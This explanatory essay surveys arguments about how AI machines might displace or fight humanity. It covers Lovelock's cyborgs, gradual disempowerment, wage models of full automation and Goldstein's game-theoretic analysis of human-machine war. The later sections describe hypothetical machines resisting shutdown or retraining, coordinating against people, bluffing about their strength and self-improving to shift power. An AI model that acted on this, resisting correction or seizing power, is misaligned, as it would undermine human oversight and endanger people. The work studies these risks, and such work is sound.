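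More immediate dangers would give machines a better reason to act. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* mentions Lovelock's fear that a huge volcanic eruption could upset the climate, and his view that a cooler planet would withstand such a shock better. Global warming is more immediate still, since it takes decades, but the people whom the machines are supposed to need are causing it.

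Machines could also cool the planet without living things. Lovelock suggested that they might cover large areas of the surface with mirrors, and in BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock* he said that humans could conceivably do this themselves. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put a haze of sulphate droplets into the upper atmosphere, which cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. Engineers have proposed using aircraft to imitate this effect. Reflecting less than 2 per cent of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs would offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This would be a large project, but far easier than designing a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person.

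Machines would have plenty of time to replace the cooling that living things provide. Plants help to counter the brightening Sun by speeding up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide over hundreds of thousands of years. Losing the forests would heat the planet sooner than that, because dead wood and soil release carbon as they decay, but machines could put up a cooling haze faster still, within a few years. Replacing living cooling might therefore take decades, and the period Lovelock calls "initially" could last no longer than that. Engineered cooling could also harm people directly, since mirrors would cool the planet even if machines put them on wheat fields instead of in deserts.

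### Why they would need people

Even if machines did rely on organic life for cooling, they would not necessarily rely on humans. In one of Lovelock's illustrations, repeated in the NZ Herald, a conifer on a hot day stays cooler than a nearby slate roof because it evaporates water, which it does without human help. Plants, algae and microbes do the cooling that he describes. In a sharp review of *Novacene* in the London Review of Books, the reviewer doubted that humans were necessary for it, and wondered whether the cyborgs would keep people out of nostalgia or because they had a sense of humour.

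Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that humans contribute to the planet "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". People can do things for the climate that trees cannot, such as agreeing to ban a pollutant. But cyborgs would have plenty of intelligence, so humans look like the easiest part of the living world to replace. Lovelock also told Powell that part of the trouble with the climate is that "there's just too many of us". A machine that accepted his whole account of Gaia might reasonably protect the rainforest and reduce the number of people.

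Today's machines need people to mine metals, make chips and repair power lines. That dependence has nothing to do with climate, and it could end long before the Sun becomes noticeably brighter.

Lovelock's conclusion that cyborgs would be peaceful because they need humans is doubtful even if the need is real. He compares it to humans' need for plants. Humans would die without plants, yet they have cleared forests, sprayed weeds and bred wheat that cannot spread its own seed. Needing plants in general does not give people a reason to spare any particular plant. Similarly, machines that needed some humans could keep a few million of them and treat the rest very badly. Mutualism, a relationship in which both species benefit, is common in nature, but it does not protect every member of either species.

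### The heat that machines give off

Lovelock pictured the cyborgs as good gardeners, but a growing population of machines would heat the planet. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. Spread over Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that is about 0.0001 watts per square metre.

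A doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly 4 watts per square metre, about 37,000 times as much heat as data centres add now. Data centres' electricity use would have to double about 15 times to heat the planet as much, which would take about 75 years if it doubled every five years. They would then use some 2,000 terawatts, around 100 times as much power as humanity now gets from all sources. The Sun will take about 170 million years to brighten enough to add the same amount of heat.

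Growth might stop well short of this, so the calculation is not a forecast. It also applies only to energy that would not otherwise have reached Earth's surface as heat, such as nuclear power or power from burning fuel. Solar panels mostly collect sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but they take up space. At an average output of 35 watts per square metre, day and night, a 2,000-terawatt system would cover some 58 million square kilometres, more than all the farmland in the world. The machines could avoid this by putting the panels at sea, or by moving their computing into orbit, where they could radiate the heat straight into space.

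Machines might want a cool planet and also want to do more computing, which warms it. A single machine government could weigh one against the other. Many competing machines would find this harder, because each would keep the benefit of its own computing while everyone shared the heat. Humans have the same problem with fossil fuels. They need a stable climate and have known for decades that they are disturbing it, but they have not stopped. Lovelock's argument does not explain why competing machines would do better, although they might be better at making and enforcing agreements.

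Waste heat alone would give machines little reason to attack people. Human energy use today releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, so getting rid of humanity would free only about 1 per cent of a heat budget of 4 watts per square metre. Land is a more likely cause of conflict. Machines that wanted half the world's fields for solar panels or mirrors would have to buy the land, take it, or wait for its owners to become too poor to keep it.

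### The technosphere and planetary intelligence

Two other theories describe humans and machines as parts of one planetary system. The geoscientist Peter Haff calls this system the technosphere, meaning the world's interconnected power grids, factories, transport networks and governments, along with the people in them. In 2014 he argued that it operates largely beyond human control, and proposed six rules for how people fit into it. One rule is that most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. Another is that most people must do at least some of the work that keeps the technosphere running. A third is that the technosphere must, in return, provide most people with an environment in which they can survive and function.

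Haff's rule about providing for people has a firmer basis than Lovelock's claim about cooling, because machines do depend on human labour at present. But if machines came to do the work, the technosphere could run without most people, and Haff's reason for expecting it to support them would disappear. Even now, the rule does not guarantee peace. The technosphere grew through two world wars, and weapons factories and armies were among its busiest parts.

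Adam Frank, David Grinspoon and Sara Walker proposed in 2022 that intelligence can belong to a whole planet, meaning that knowledge gathered and used on a planetary scale could become part of how the planet's systems work. They described four stages. A planet first has an immature biosphere, which has little effect on it, and later a mature one, in which living things help maintain the conditions for life. They place Earth today in the third stage, an immature technosphere, which changes the planet without helping to sustain it. A mature technosphere would deliberately sustain both itself and the biosphere.

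The phasing-out of chlorofluorocarbons is a small example of what a mature technosphere might do routinely. Lovelock used his own instrument to detect these refrigerator chemicals in air far from any factory, other scientists discovered that they destroy ozone, and governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The arrangement was peaceful because no country could have protected the ozone layer alone, so governments had to negotiate. Powerful machines might not need anyone's agreement to manage the climate. They could impose a temperature on eight billion people by force and hold it steady for a million years. Such a planet could still do very well by the standard of Frank, Grinspoon and Walker's theory, which is about what a planet needs in order to last.

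## Gradual obsolescence without any attack

Lovelock expected machines to treat people well because the machines would need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI did that work instead, these institutions could carry on while doing less and less for people.

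Humanity could lose power to AI even if no system wanted power and each did exactly what its owner asked. A firm would replace its accountants because software was cheaper, and a lonely man would talk to a chatbot because it was always available. Kulveit and colleagues think that enough choices like these could permanently disempower humanity. They think this might even lead to extinction, since people need a lot of land, food and energy, which an economy that ran without them could put to other uses.

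### Three systems that have depended on people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or buy elsewhere. They also do so without trying, because a government or an industry that depends on people cannot keep going if it ruins them all. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more than voting or boycotts, and that it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

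In the economy, gradual obsolescence would work through wages and spending. US consumer spending is about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour is about 60 per cent. A café tries to sell coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and most of them earn that money by working. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI. Firms that kept their staff out of loyalty would have higher costs than their competitors. The change could begin before AI was good enough to do the work. If people expect machines to take over translation, students have little reason to spend years learning Finnish and agencies have little reason to train them.

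People might stay rich in absolute terms, living on investments or government payments, while most of the economy turned to building computers and running calculations that nobody had asked for. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people become poor while the economy grows because AI firms outbid them for land and energy, as happened to the islanders whose power station came to supply data centres.

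Culture, including beliefs, habits, art and media, has spread because people copy it from one another. Many harmful ideas have spread widely this way. But a creed that destroyed its followers ran out of people to spread it, which limited the damage. That limit would weaken if AI systems came to write, recommend and read most of what circulates.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. The episode did little harm, and people did most of the spreading because Sydney amused and alarmed them. It shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one machine to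 another through public text, but not that such patterns can spread without a human audience.

States have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who needed recruits and revenue had reason to offer schooling and political rights in return, and even a dictator needs police who will obey him. AI could make rulers less dependent on all of these people. Automated surveillance might let a government break up protests before they grew, and autonomous weapons could be used against a crowd that soldiers might refuse to fire on. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need AI help to find out what the law required.

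Taxation is the clearest case. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, so the government loses money when people are too sick or too badly educated to work. If taxes on AI profits supplied most of that revenue instead, the government would lose little if the schools decayed but a great deal if the AI firms moved abroad. It might still hold elections, but it would have less reason to care whether people were unhappy with the results.

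Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, one that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Moravec cited Kuwait and its neighbours as evidence that people can live contentedly without hard work, but the same countries show how little say in government such people may have. The wider evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Still, Norway needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army. A state that got both its money and its staff from AI would be a more extreme case than any oil exporter.

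### How pressure spreads from one system to another

The three systems can correct each other, as when governments regulate firms and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI firms would have similar opportunities, and companies with large investments in AI already own most of the biggest social media sites.

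Attempts to repair one system can also weaken another. Suppose automation puts millions of people out of work, and voters respond by electing a government that taxes the AI firms and pays everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but households that once supported the government with their taxes now depend on it for their living, and the government depends on the AI firms for revenue. Voters have solved the economic problem by trusting the state more, just as it has less reason to serve them. Moravec's pension from birth would have the same effect.

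Protecting culture raises a similar difficulty. A government that restricted AI-made news to keep machines from manipulating voters would gain more control over what voters read. People who had grown fond of their AI companions might also resist the rules, seeing them as a threat to those companions.

Each of these mechanisms is plausible, but *Gradual Disempowerment* does not estimate how strong any of them is. Influence can also run the other way, since a government that still answered to its voters could use its power to keep the economy working for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect harmful influence to prevail because companies and countries that hand more decisions to AI gain on their rivals, while those that hold back lose the means to influence anyone else.

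### What full automation does to wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) work out when AI would drive wages down. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how difficult they are to automate. In their model, machines can do every task below a level of difficulty that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

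Their equations allow a small worked example, here with invented quantities. An economy has four machines for every worker, and a machine does as much work as a person on any task it can do. Let m be the share of tasks that machines can do. Until m reaches 80 per cent, output per worker is

Y = 1 / (m²/4 + (1 − m)²)

and the wage, which equals the extra output from a little more labour, is

w = (1 − m)² × Y²

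| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

In this example, automation raises wages at first, because machines supply plenty of some tasks and make the tasks that only people can do more valuable. Once about 55 per cent of tasks are automated, wages fall because workers are crowding into fewer and fewer tasks. At 80 per cent, people are no longer scarcer than machines, so an extra worker adds exactly as much to output as an extra machine, and from then on earns the same. Wages are then at their lowest, although a fifth of tasks still require a human.

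Wages depend less on the number of machines than on whether some tasks still need people. Suppose the economy keeps investing until it has 99 machines per worker. If machines can do every task, output per worker rises to 100 but the wage is still 1. If a fifth of tasks still need people, output per worker is only about 21.5, but the wage is about 18.5.

Korinek and Suh simulated full automation arriving in 20 years and in five. Wages collapsed before automation was complete in both cases, after about three years in the faster one, and the economy went on to grow by 18 per cent a year.

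*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that the cost of computing limits wages. If the computing needed to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work rents for $9, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $9 an hour. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, because computing is scarce and each hour she works frees $9 worth of it for something else. But her pay is now tied to the cost of replacing her, so it stops rising as the economy gets richer. If better software halved the computing needed for her job, and the rental price per unit of computing stayed the same, the limit on her wage would fall to $4.50 an hour. Restrepo assumes that such improvements eventually stop.

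As computing grows, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers about 10²¹. On those figures, computing would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains. The comparison is only a rough guide to how far off a near-zero labour share is, because an AI might need far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

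Restrepo also concludes, more cheerfully, that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. Workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so if a competitive economy employs them elsewhere, they must be worth at least as much there. The apparent contradiction with Korinek and Suh arises because his starting point is an economy with no computing at all. In the table, too, the final wage is no lower than the wage before any automation, though it is far below the peak.

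The argument also fails if the people in the zone need land or energy that AI firms also want. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AI to help expand the supply. But when Korinek and Suh reran their slowest scenario with a tenth of income going to the owners of a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peaked after about ten years and then fell, even though machines never became able to do every task.

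### Whether people would find new work

Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries without this result. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, 2018) offers an explanation. New technology takes over old tasks but also creates new ones, which people at first do better than machines. If new tasks appear as fast as old ones disappear, labour can keep its share of income. The paper links about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 to new job titles.

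Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old mental operations. The job of prompt engineer did not exist before generative AI, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that could do all of this could do the new job as soon as it appeared. The reply is convincing if AI can do everything a brain does, but if it can do only most things, new tasks could keep people employed for a very long time.

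Wages can rise forever if there is no end to the harder tasks. With the settings that Korinek and Suh chose, this happens as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year, because investment in machines then raises the value of the remaining human work faster than automation removes that work. They also model a case in which the harder tasks run out because a brain has finite computing power.

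Another hope comes from the theory of trade, in which each country specialises in what it does relatively best. Humans might specialise in the same way even if AI were better at everything. Restrepo agrees that they would still have work, but argues that their wages would not keep up with the economy. If they specialised in something that growth depends on, such as producing energy, the limited number of workers would hold back the economy, so it would be worth automating that work too. Less essential work, such as live music, would not need to be automated, but the pay for it could not rise above the cost of automating it.

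People might also choose to keep some jobs human. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of them could keep wages growing after full automation became possible. Keeping judges and lawmakers human would also leave people making many of the decisions whose transfer to machines would amount to a succession.

### Horses and mules after the tractor

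In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of human workers to that of farm horses after the tractor. According to US Department of Agriculture figures, American farms had about 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3.1 million in 1960. Tractors increased from about 250,000 in 1920 to 4.7 million in 1960.

The number of horses grew throughout the railway age because horses still hauled goods to and from the station. The wage table shows the same pattern, in which partial automation raises the value of whatever machines can't yet do. Tractors, lorries and cars then took over most of the remaining work. A horse could still pull a plough in 1960, but in most places its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed.

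The horse population shrank without any campaign to eliminate it. The decline averaged a little under 5 per cent a year, slow enough that breeding fewer foals could have accounted for most of it, although owners also sold many horses for slaughter. The United States had about 6.7 million horses in 2023, most of them kept for riding, racing or companionship.

The most important difference from horses is that people can own machines, which full automation makes very productive. Horses had no savings, and their owners decided whether to feed and breed them. In the worked example with four machines per worker, someone who earned the bottom wage of 1 and also owned four machines would have an income of 5, almost twice the peak wage. But ownership is very unequal, and the poorer half of US households holds only about 2.5 per cent of household wealth. People without property would need something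 like the universal income that Restrepo discusses, or a public share in the world's computing.

Unlike horses, people can also vote for such a share, which is a strong reason to expect a different outcome in a democracy that acts in time. But votes and property titles protect people only while the state honours them, and a state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues also point to the English landed aristocracy, who were powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families kept their estates for generations afterwards. Most people would prefer that outcome to the fate of the horses, but it is still a loss of control.

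### What the labour market shows so far

AI has not yet automated enough work to test these theories. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records to study the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew, so the study does not show AI displacing workers in general.

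AI may not be the only cause of the gap. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back, and a tax change that took effect in 2022 made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to rule out some of these explanations by comparing jobs within the same firm and by leaving out technology firms, and the gap remained. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations and found almost no effect on their pay or hours. Its data end in 2024, and AI has improved a lot since then.

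In its business survey, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Fewer than 4 per cent said yes in 2023, and the share has more than doubled since. But a firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a call centre that AI runs almost entirely, so the share is a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced.

If AI is causing the gap among young workers, that would support the worry about training. Firms that stop hiring beginners will later have fewer experienced workers and more reason to rely on AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions to find out whether people are losing influence as well as jobs. The share of government revenue that comes from wages would also be useful, and governments already collect that data.

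### The case against a smooth decline

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) argues that accounts of gradual obsolescence treat society as too passive. In his view, they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People act on their beliefs about what is happening to them, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Workers who blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management may likewise organise against AI.

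Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812; the English farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s; and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. He thinks many of the people AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. On the other side he imagines "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs or attachments depend on the technology and who would defend it. The two camps might come into open conflict, some of it possibly violent.

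He also objects to the idea that disempowerment would be global. The European Union's strong labour protections might cushion the loss of jobs. China's ruling party keeps tight control over companies and could limit how they use AI. The United States has regulated much less. Jedlička therefore expects outcomes to differ from place to place, with sudden changes. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become powerful enough to change how AI develops. For example, people frightened by a forecast of disempowerment could act to prevent it.

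The charge of passivity is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they propose remedies, including taxes on AI and required human oversight. But they discuss protest mostly at a late stage, when an AI-equipped state could suppress it, and say little about what unions, parties and movements might achieve before then. Resistance to machines has also had more success than the word "Luddite" suggests. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the Swing rioters were the most successful machine-breakers of the nineteenth century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Steam threshers did spread later.

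Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that their argument holds even if the decline is uneven, as long as the pressure returns after each backlash. Differences between countries may even strengthen the argument. They warn that if some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. A cautious Europe, for example, might hold out for decades and still have to live under terms set by others.

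Slowing automation would also mean giving up more output over time. Korinek and Suh modeled slowing it to whatever speed made wages grow fastest. In their 20-year scenario, this limit had no effect until year 14. After that, wages grew rapidly instead of collapsing, but the country gave up a growing share of what it could have produced, and eventually almost all of it. Voters might accept a small loss to protect their jobs, but they would find it much harder to refuse a hundredfold increase in wealth, especially while a rival country was taking it.

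This answer depends on competition being stronger than cooperation, which is not always true. Governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, although substitutes were fairly cheap. Jedlička concedes that a revolt could fail and strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His critique makes a smooth, worldwide decline look unlikely, but it gives no strong reason to think unrest would reverse the decline.

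Strikes would be much more effective before AGI than after it. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI, at a time when the studios could not make their shows without writers.

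## War between humanity and machines of similar power

People who saw their influence shrinking might fight to keep it, and machines that expected to be switched off might fight to survive. Yet most conflicts of interest never become wars, because war is destructive and both sides can usually do better by making a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein says he thinks there is a significant chance that a conflict between humans and machines would lead to war, even if both sides were entirely rational.

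His argument covers only machines that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with human ones, and can anticipate what people will do and plan around it. Weaker machines would pose little threat, and far stronger ones would have no reason to bargain, just as people do not negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill.

The machines must also be able to act together, and Goldstein describes how they might learn to. AI workers could strike against the firms that employ them, pool money for research that benefits them all, and make joint decisions by online polling. Eventually they might pay for a police force to protect them from hostile people and rogue machines, and it could grow strong enough to resist a small country. But he thinks machines could fight without a government of their own. Most wars today are civil wars, and loosely organised machines could fight a guerrilla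 war inside existing countries, especially those with weak governments.

In the argument, humanity is one side and the machines are the other. In a real conflict, some governments and firms would probably depend on the machines or hope to use them against rivals, so humans might fight on both sides.

### Why a deal usually beats a war

Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, which he takes from a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon. Two sides, A and B, are dividing a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war leaves. Let p be A's chance of winning and d the share of the pot that war destroys. On average, A gets p(1 − d) from war and B gets (1 − p)(1 − d). These are their disagreement points, or what each side gets if bargaining fails.

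Each side prefers any deal that gives it more than its disagreement point. Both therefore gain from peace if A's share lies between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The paper prints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what B expects from war. If humans and machines each have a 50 per cent chance of victory and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources from war. Any split that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than fighting.

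The distance between the two limits is always d, the share that war would destroy. If humans had only a 30 per cent chance of winning, they would expect 0.24 from war and the machines 0.56. Humans could then get between 0.24 and 0.44 in a deal. These terms are worse for humans, but the range of possible deals is just as wide, so being weaker does not by itself lead to war.

Peace could still require large concessions from humans. If they held 90 per cent of the resources and had an even chance of winning a war, they would have to give up a third of what they owned before the machines preferred peace. Such a deal would avoid fighting, but it would rest on a threat of force and could leave humans worse off.

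### Disagreement about who would win

The model assumes that both sides agree on p. If each is too confident, the amounts they expect from war may add up to more than there is to divide. If war destroys a fifth of the resources, this happens when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 per cent. Suppose humans put their chance at 70 per cent and machines put theirs at 50. Humans then expect 0.56 of the resources from war and machines expect 0.40, so a deal is still possible. If the machines put their chance at 60 per cent, they expect 0.48, and the total of 1.04 is more than any deal can provide.

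Modest overconfidence therefore does not rule out a deal, and the more destructive a war would be, the more overconfident the two sides can be and still reach one. If both sides knew that war would destroy over half of everything, they could find a deal even if each was certain of victory.

Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome would be hard to predict. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war. The sides might fight over data and networks instead of land, and nobody has experience of such a war. Biological weapons that kill people might not affect software. Engineers don't fully understand how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions.

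But two sides that were unsure who would win could still make a deal if both thought the odds were even. Goldstein recognises this and argues that their estimates would also diverge, partly because machines might analyse the same evidence differently from people. This is the weakest of his reasons, because different methods could just as easily make both sides too cautious. A better one is that many people may always see machines as docile tools, and so assume that humans are bound to win. People who were certain of victory would demand at least 0.8 of the resources, and machines would accept that only if they put their own chance of winning at 25 per cent or less.

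He also expects both sides to bluff. This problem would be hard to overcome even if both sides meant well. A machine that had found a flaw in the power grid's software could prove its strength by describing the flaw, but engineers would then repair it. If the machine only claimed to have found a flaw, people would have good reason to doubt the claim.

### When the balance of power is moving

A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a conflict. It can cause a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. Goldstein expects machines to grow stronger for three reasons. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, and they sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly. They may also increasingly improve themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next.

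A simple example shows how this could make war rational. Suppose there are two rounds, each with resources worth 1. War destroys a fifth of the resources, and the winner of a war in the first round keeps what is left from both rounds. Humans have a 70 per cent chance of winning in the first round, so they expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 from fighting immediately. If humans make peace instead, the machines grow stronger and leave them only what they could expect from fighting in the second round.

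| Humans' chance of winning later | Value of war now | Second-round share | Most that peace can yield | Share humans need today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.12 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.08, more than there is |
| 30% | 1.12 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 0.88 |

If humans' chance of winning later falls to 5 per cent, they do better by attacking now, because they would get only 1.04 in total even if the machines handed over everything in the first round. If their chance falls only to 30 per cent, they do better with any deal that gives them more than 0.88 in the first round. The machines would accept such a deal too, because they would get at least 0.76 in the second round, compared with 0.48 in total from an early war. With these figures, a deal is possible as long as humans' later chance is above 15 per cent.

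In the first case, both sides would do better from a deal than from a war. If the machines could bind themselves to leave humans 0.2 in the second round, humans could get 1.2 in total and the machines 0.8. But when the second round came, humans would have almost no chance in a war, and nothing would stop the machines from cutting the humans' share to 0.04. Even machines that meant to keep their promise would have trouble proving that they would keep it.

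The example assumes that an early victory lasts. People who destroyed one generation of machines would also have to stop anyone from building another. If there were an even chance that new machines would be just as strong by the second round, an early war would be worth only about 0.85 to humans, and they would do better to make a deal.

Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attack intended to prevent a power shift. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. The rising side normally prefers to wait, but machines that expected humans to attack might strike first.

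According to Goldstein, Fearon argued in 1996 that rational opponents may still be able to avoid war if power shifts continuously. A large, sudden shift is more dangerous, and a rapid shift also gives the declining side less time to find allies or reach an understanding.

Some deals would themselves shift power. Agreeing to keep an off-switch would weaken the machines, and being allowed to improve themselves would strengthen them. Goldstein compares such disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would allow a limited shift in power. But the example above suggests that a limited shift need not cause war. Humans could accept some improvement if they could verify that it went no further.

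### Keeping a war limited

If war broke out, both sides might still want to spare cities or avoid certain weapons. Goldstein models this choice as a game called a stag hunt. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff, and the second is the machines'.

| | Machines fight a total war | Machines fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humans fight a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

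Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that holds back alone gets nothing, so each will fight a total war if it expects the other to. The game has two Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. With these numbers, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with focal points, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. People who must all name the same positive number without communicating tend to choose 1. In war, a river, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as a focal point for limiting the fighting. These limits often depend on symmetry. A country that spares its enemy's cities gives the enemy a reason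 to do the same.

Goldstein thinks a war with machines would lack many focal points. If every AI system could fight, there might be no machine civilians for humans to offer to spare in return for their own. Machines might have no farms or homes. Their data centres might be inside human cities, so attacks on them could kill many people. Distance makes it harder for human armies to control territory, but it might not weaken software at all.

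Goldstein may exaggerate the asymmetry between humans and machines. Machines need chip factories, power stations and cables, which are easy to find and slow to replace. Both sides would need the power grid, so it might even serve as a focal point for limiting the war. He himself revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that enemies publish "price lists" for attacks. A list for this war might match each human city with a particular computing cluster. Limits on biological weapons are harder to foresee, because humans could not retaliate against machines with a plague.

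Without focal points, a war would be more destructive but not necessarily more likely. If both sides expected a total war to destroy 60 per cent of everything instead of 20, the range of deals both preferred to war would be three times as wide. The danger is greatest when one side starts a war it expects to stay small and then cannot limit it.

Other causes of war have less to do with rational calculation. Goldstein notes that machines may force people to decide quickly, which leads to mistakes. Leaders might also blame machines for lost jobs and start a war to distract the public, as some think Argentina's rulers did when they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Gradual job losses could therefore give leaders a motive for war long before machines had taken over most work.

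### Remedies that pull against each other

Goldstein proposes remedies for each of his three main causes. Better tests of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems work, and war games could bring the two sides' estimates closer together. Limits on how fast AI improves, including a ban on AI systems improving other AI systems, would slow the power shift. He suggests creating focal points by keeping military and civilian machines clearly separate, giving machines physical bodies, or even giving them their own state in a place such as Antarctica.

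He also suggests making it harder for machines to unite against people. Developers could build AI systems that think in very different ways, and countries could give their machines some rights so that the machines felt loyal to existing states. He uses Schelling's example of a man with six bullets facing a mob of twenty, who could overpower him only if they coordinated.

These remedies conflict. A machine state would provide a clear border, but it would also give machines the government and territory they might otherwise lack. If machines were too divided to fight a war together, no one could make a binding peace on behalf of all of them.

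Goldstein hopes democracy would also help, because democracies almost never fight one another. Machines might become citizens of existing democracies or have a democratic state of their own. But software is easy to copy, and machine citizens who could copy themselves might soon outvote humans and succeed them through elections, without a war.

### Trade in place of a single contest

Another way to avoid war is to make peace more profitable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, although they are not human and often have goals that differ from the public's.

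The proposal applies to machines of "moderate power", which people cannot reliably control but which would still risk something in a war. Salib and Goldstein describe the situation in which these machines have no rights as a game where each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the machines down, retraining them or forcing them to serve human goals. For machines, it means permanently disempowering people. The payoffs are invented, and the first number is again the humans' payoff.

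| | Machines attack | Machines ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore machines** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humanity and the machines face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, although both would be better off at peace than at war. Threats of punishment do not deter machines that already expect people to destroy them, because they have nothing more to lose.

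A right not to be deleted might make machines willing to obey people instead of fighting them, but Salib and Goldstein find this solution fragile. Machines would doubt that humans meant to respect a right that required humans to give up so much. The solution also works only for some payoffs. Machines would need to get more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to war, and humans would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the machines alone. A total of 5,000 is enough for both, but if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, the total would be too small.

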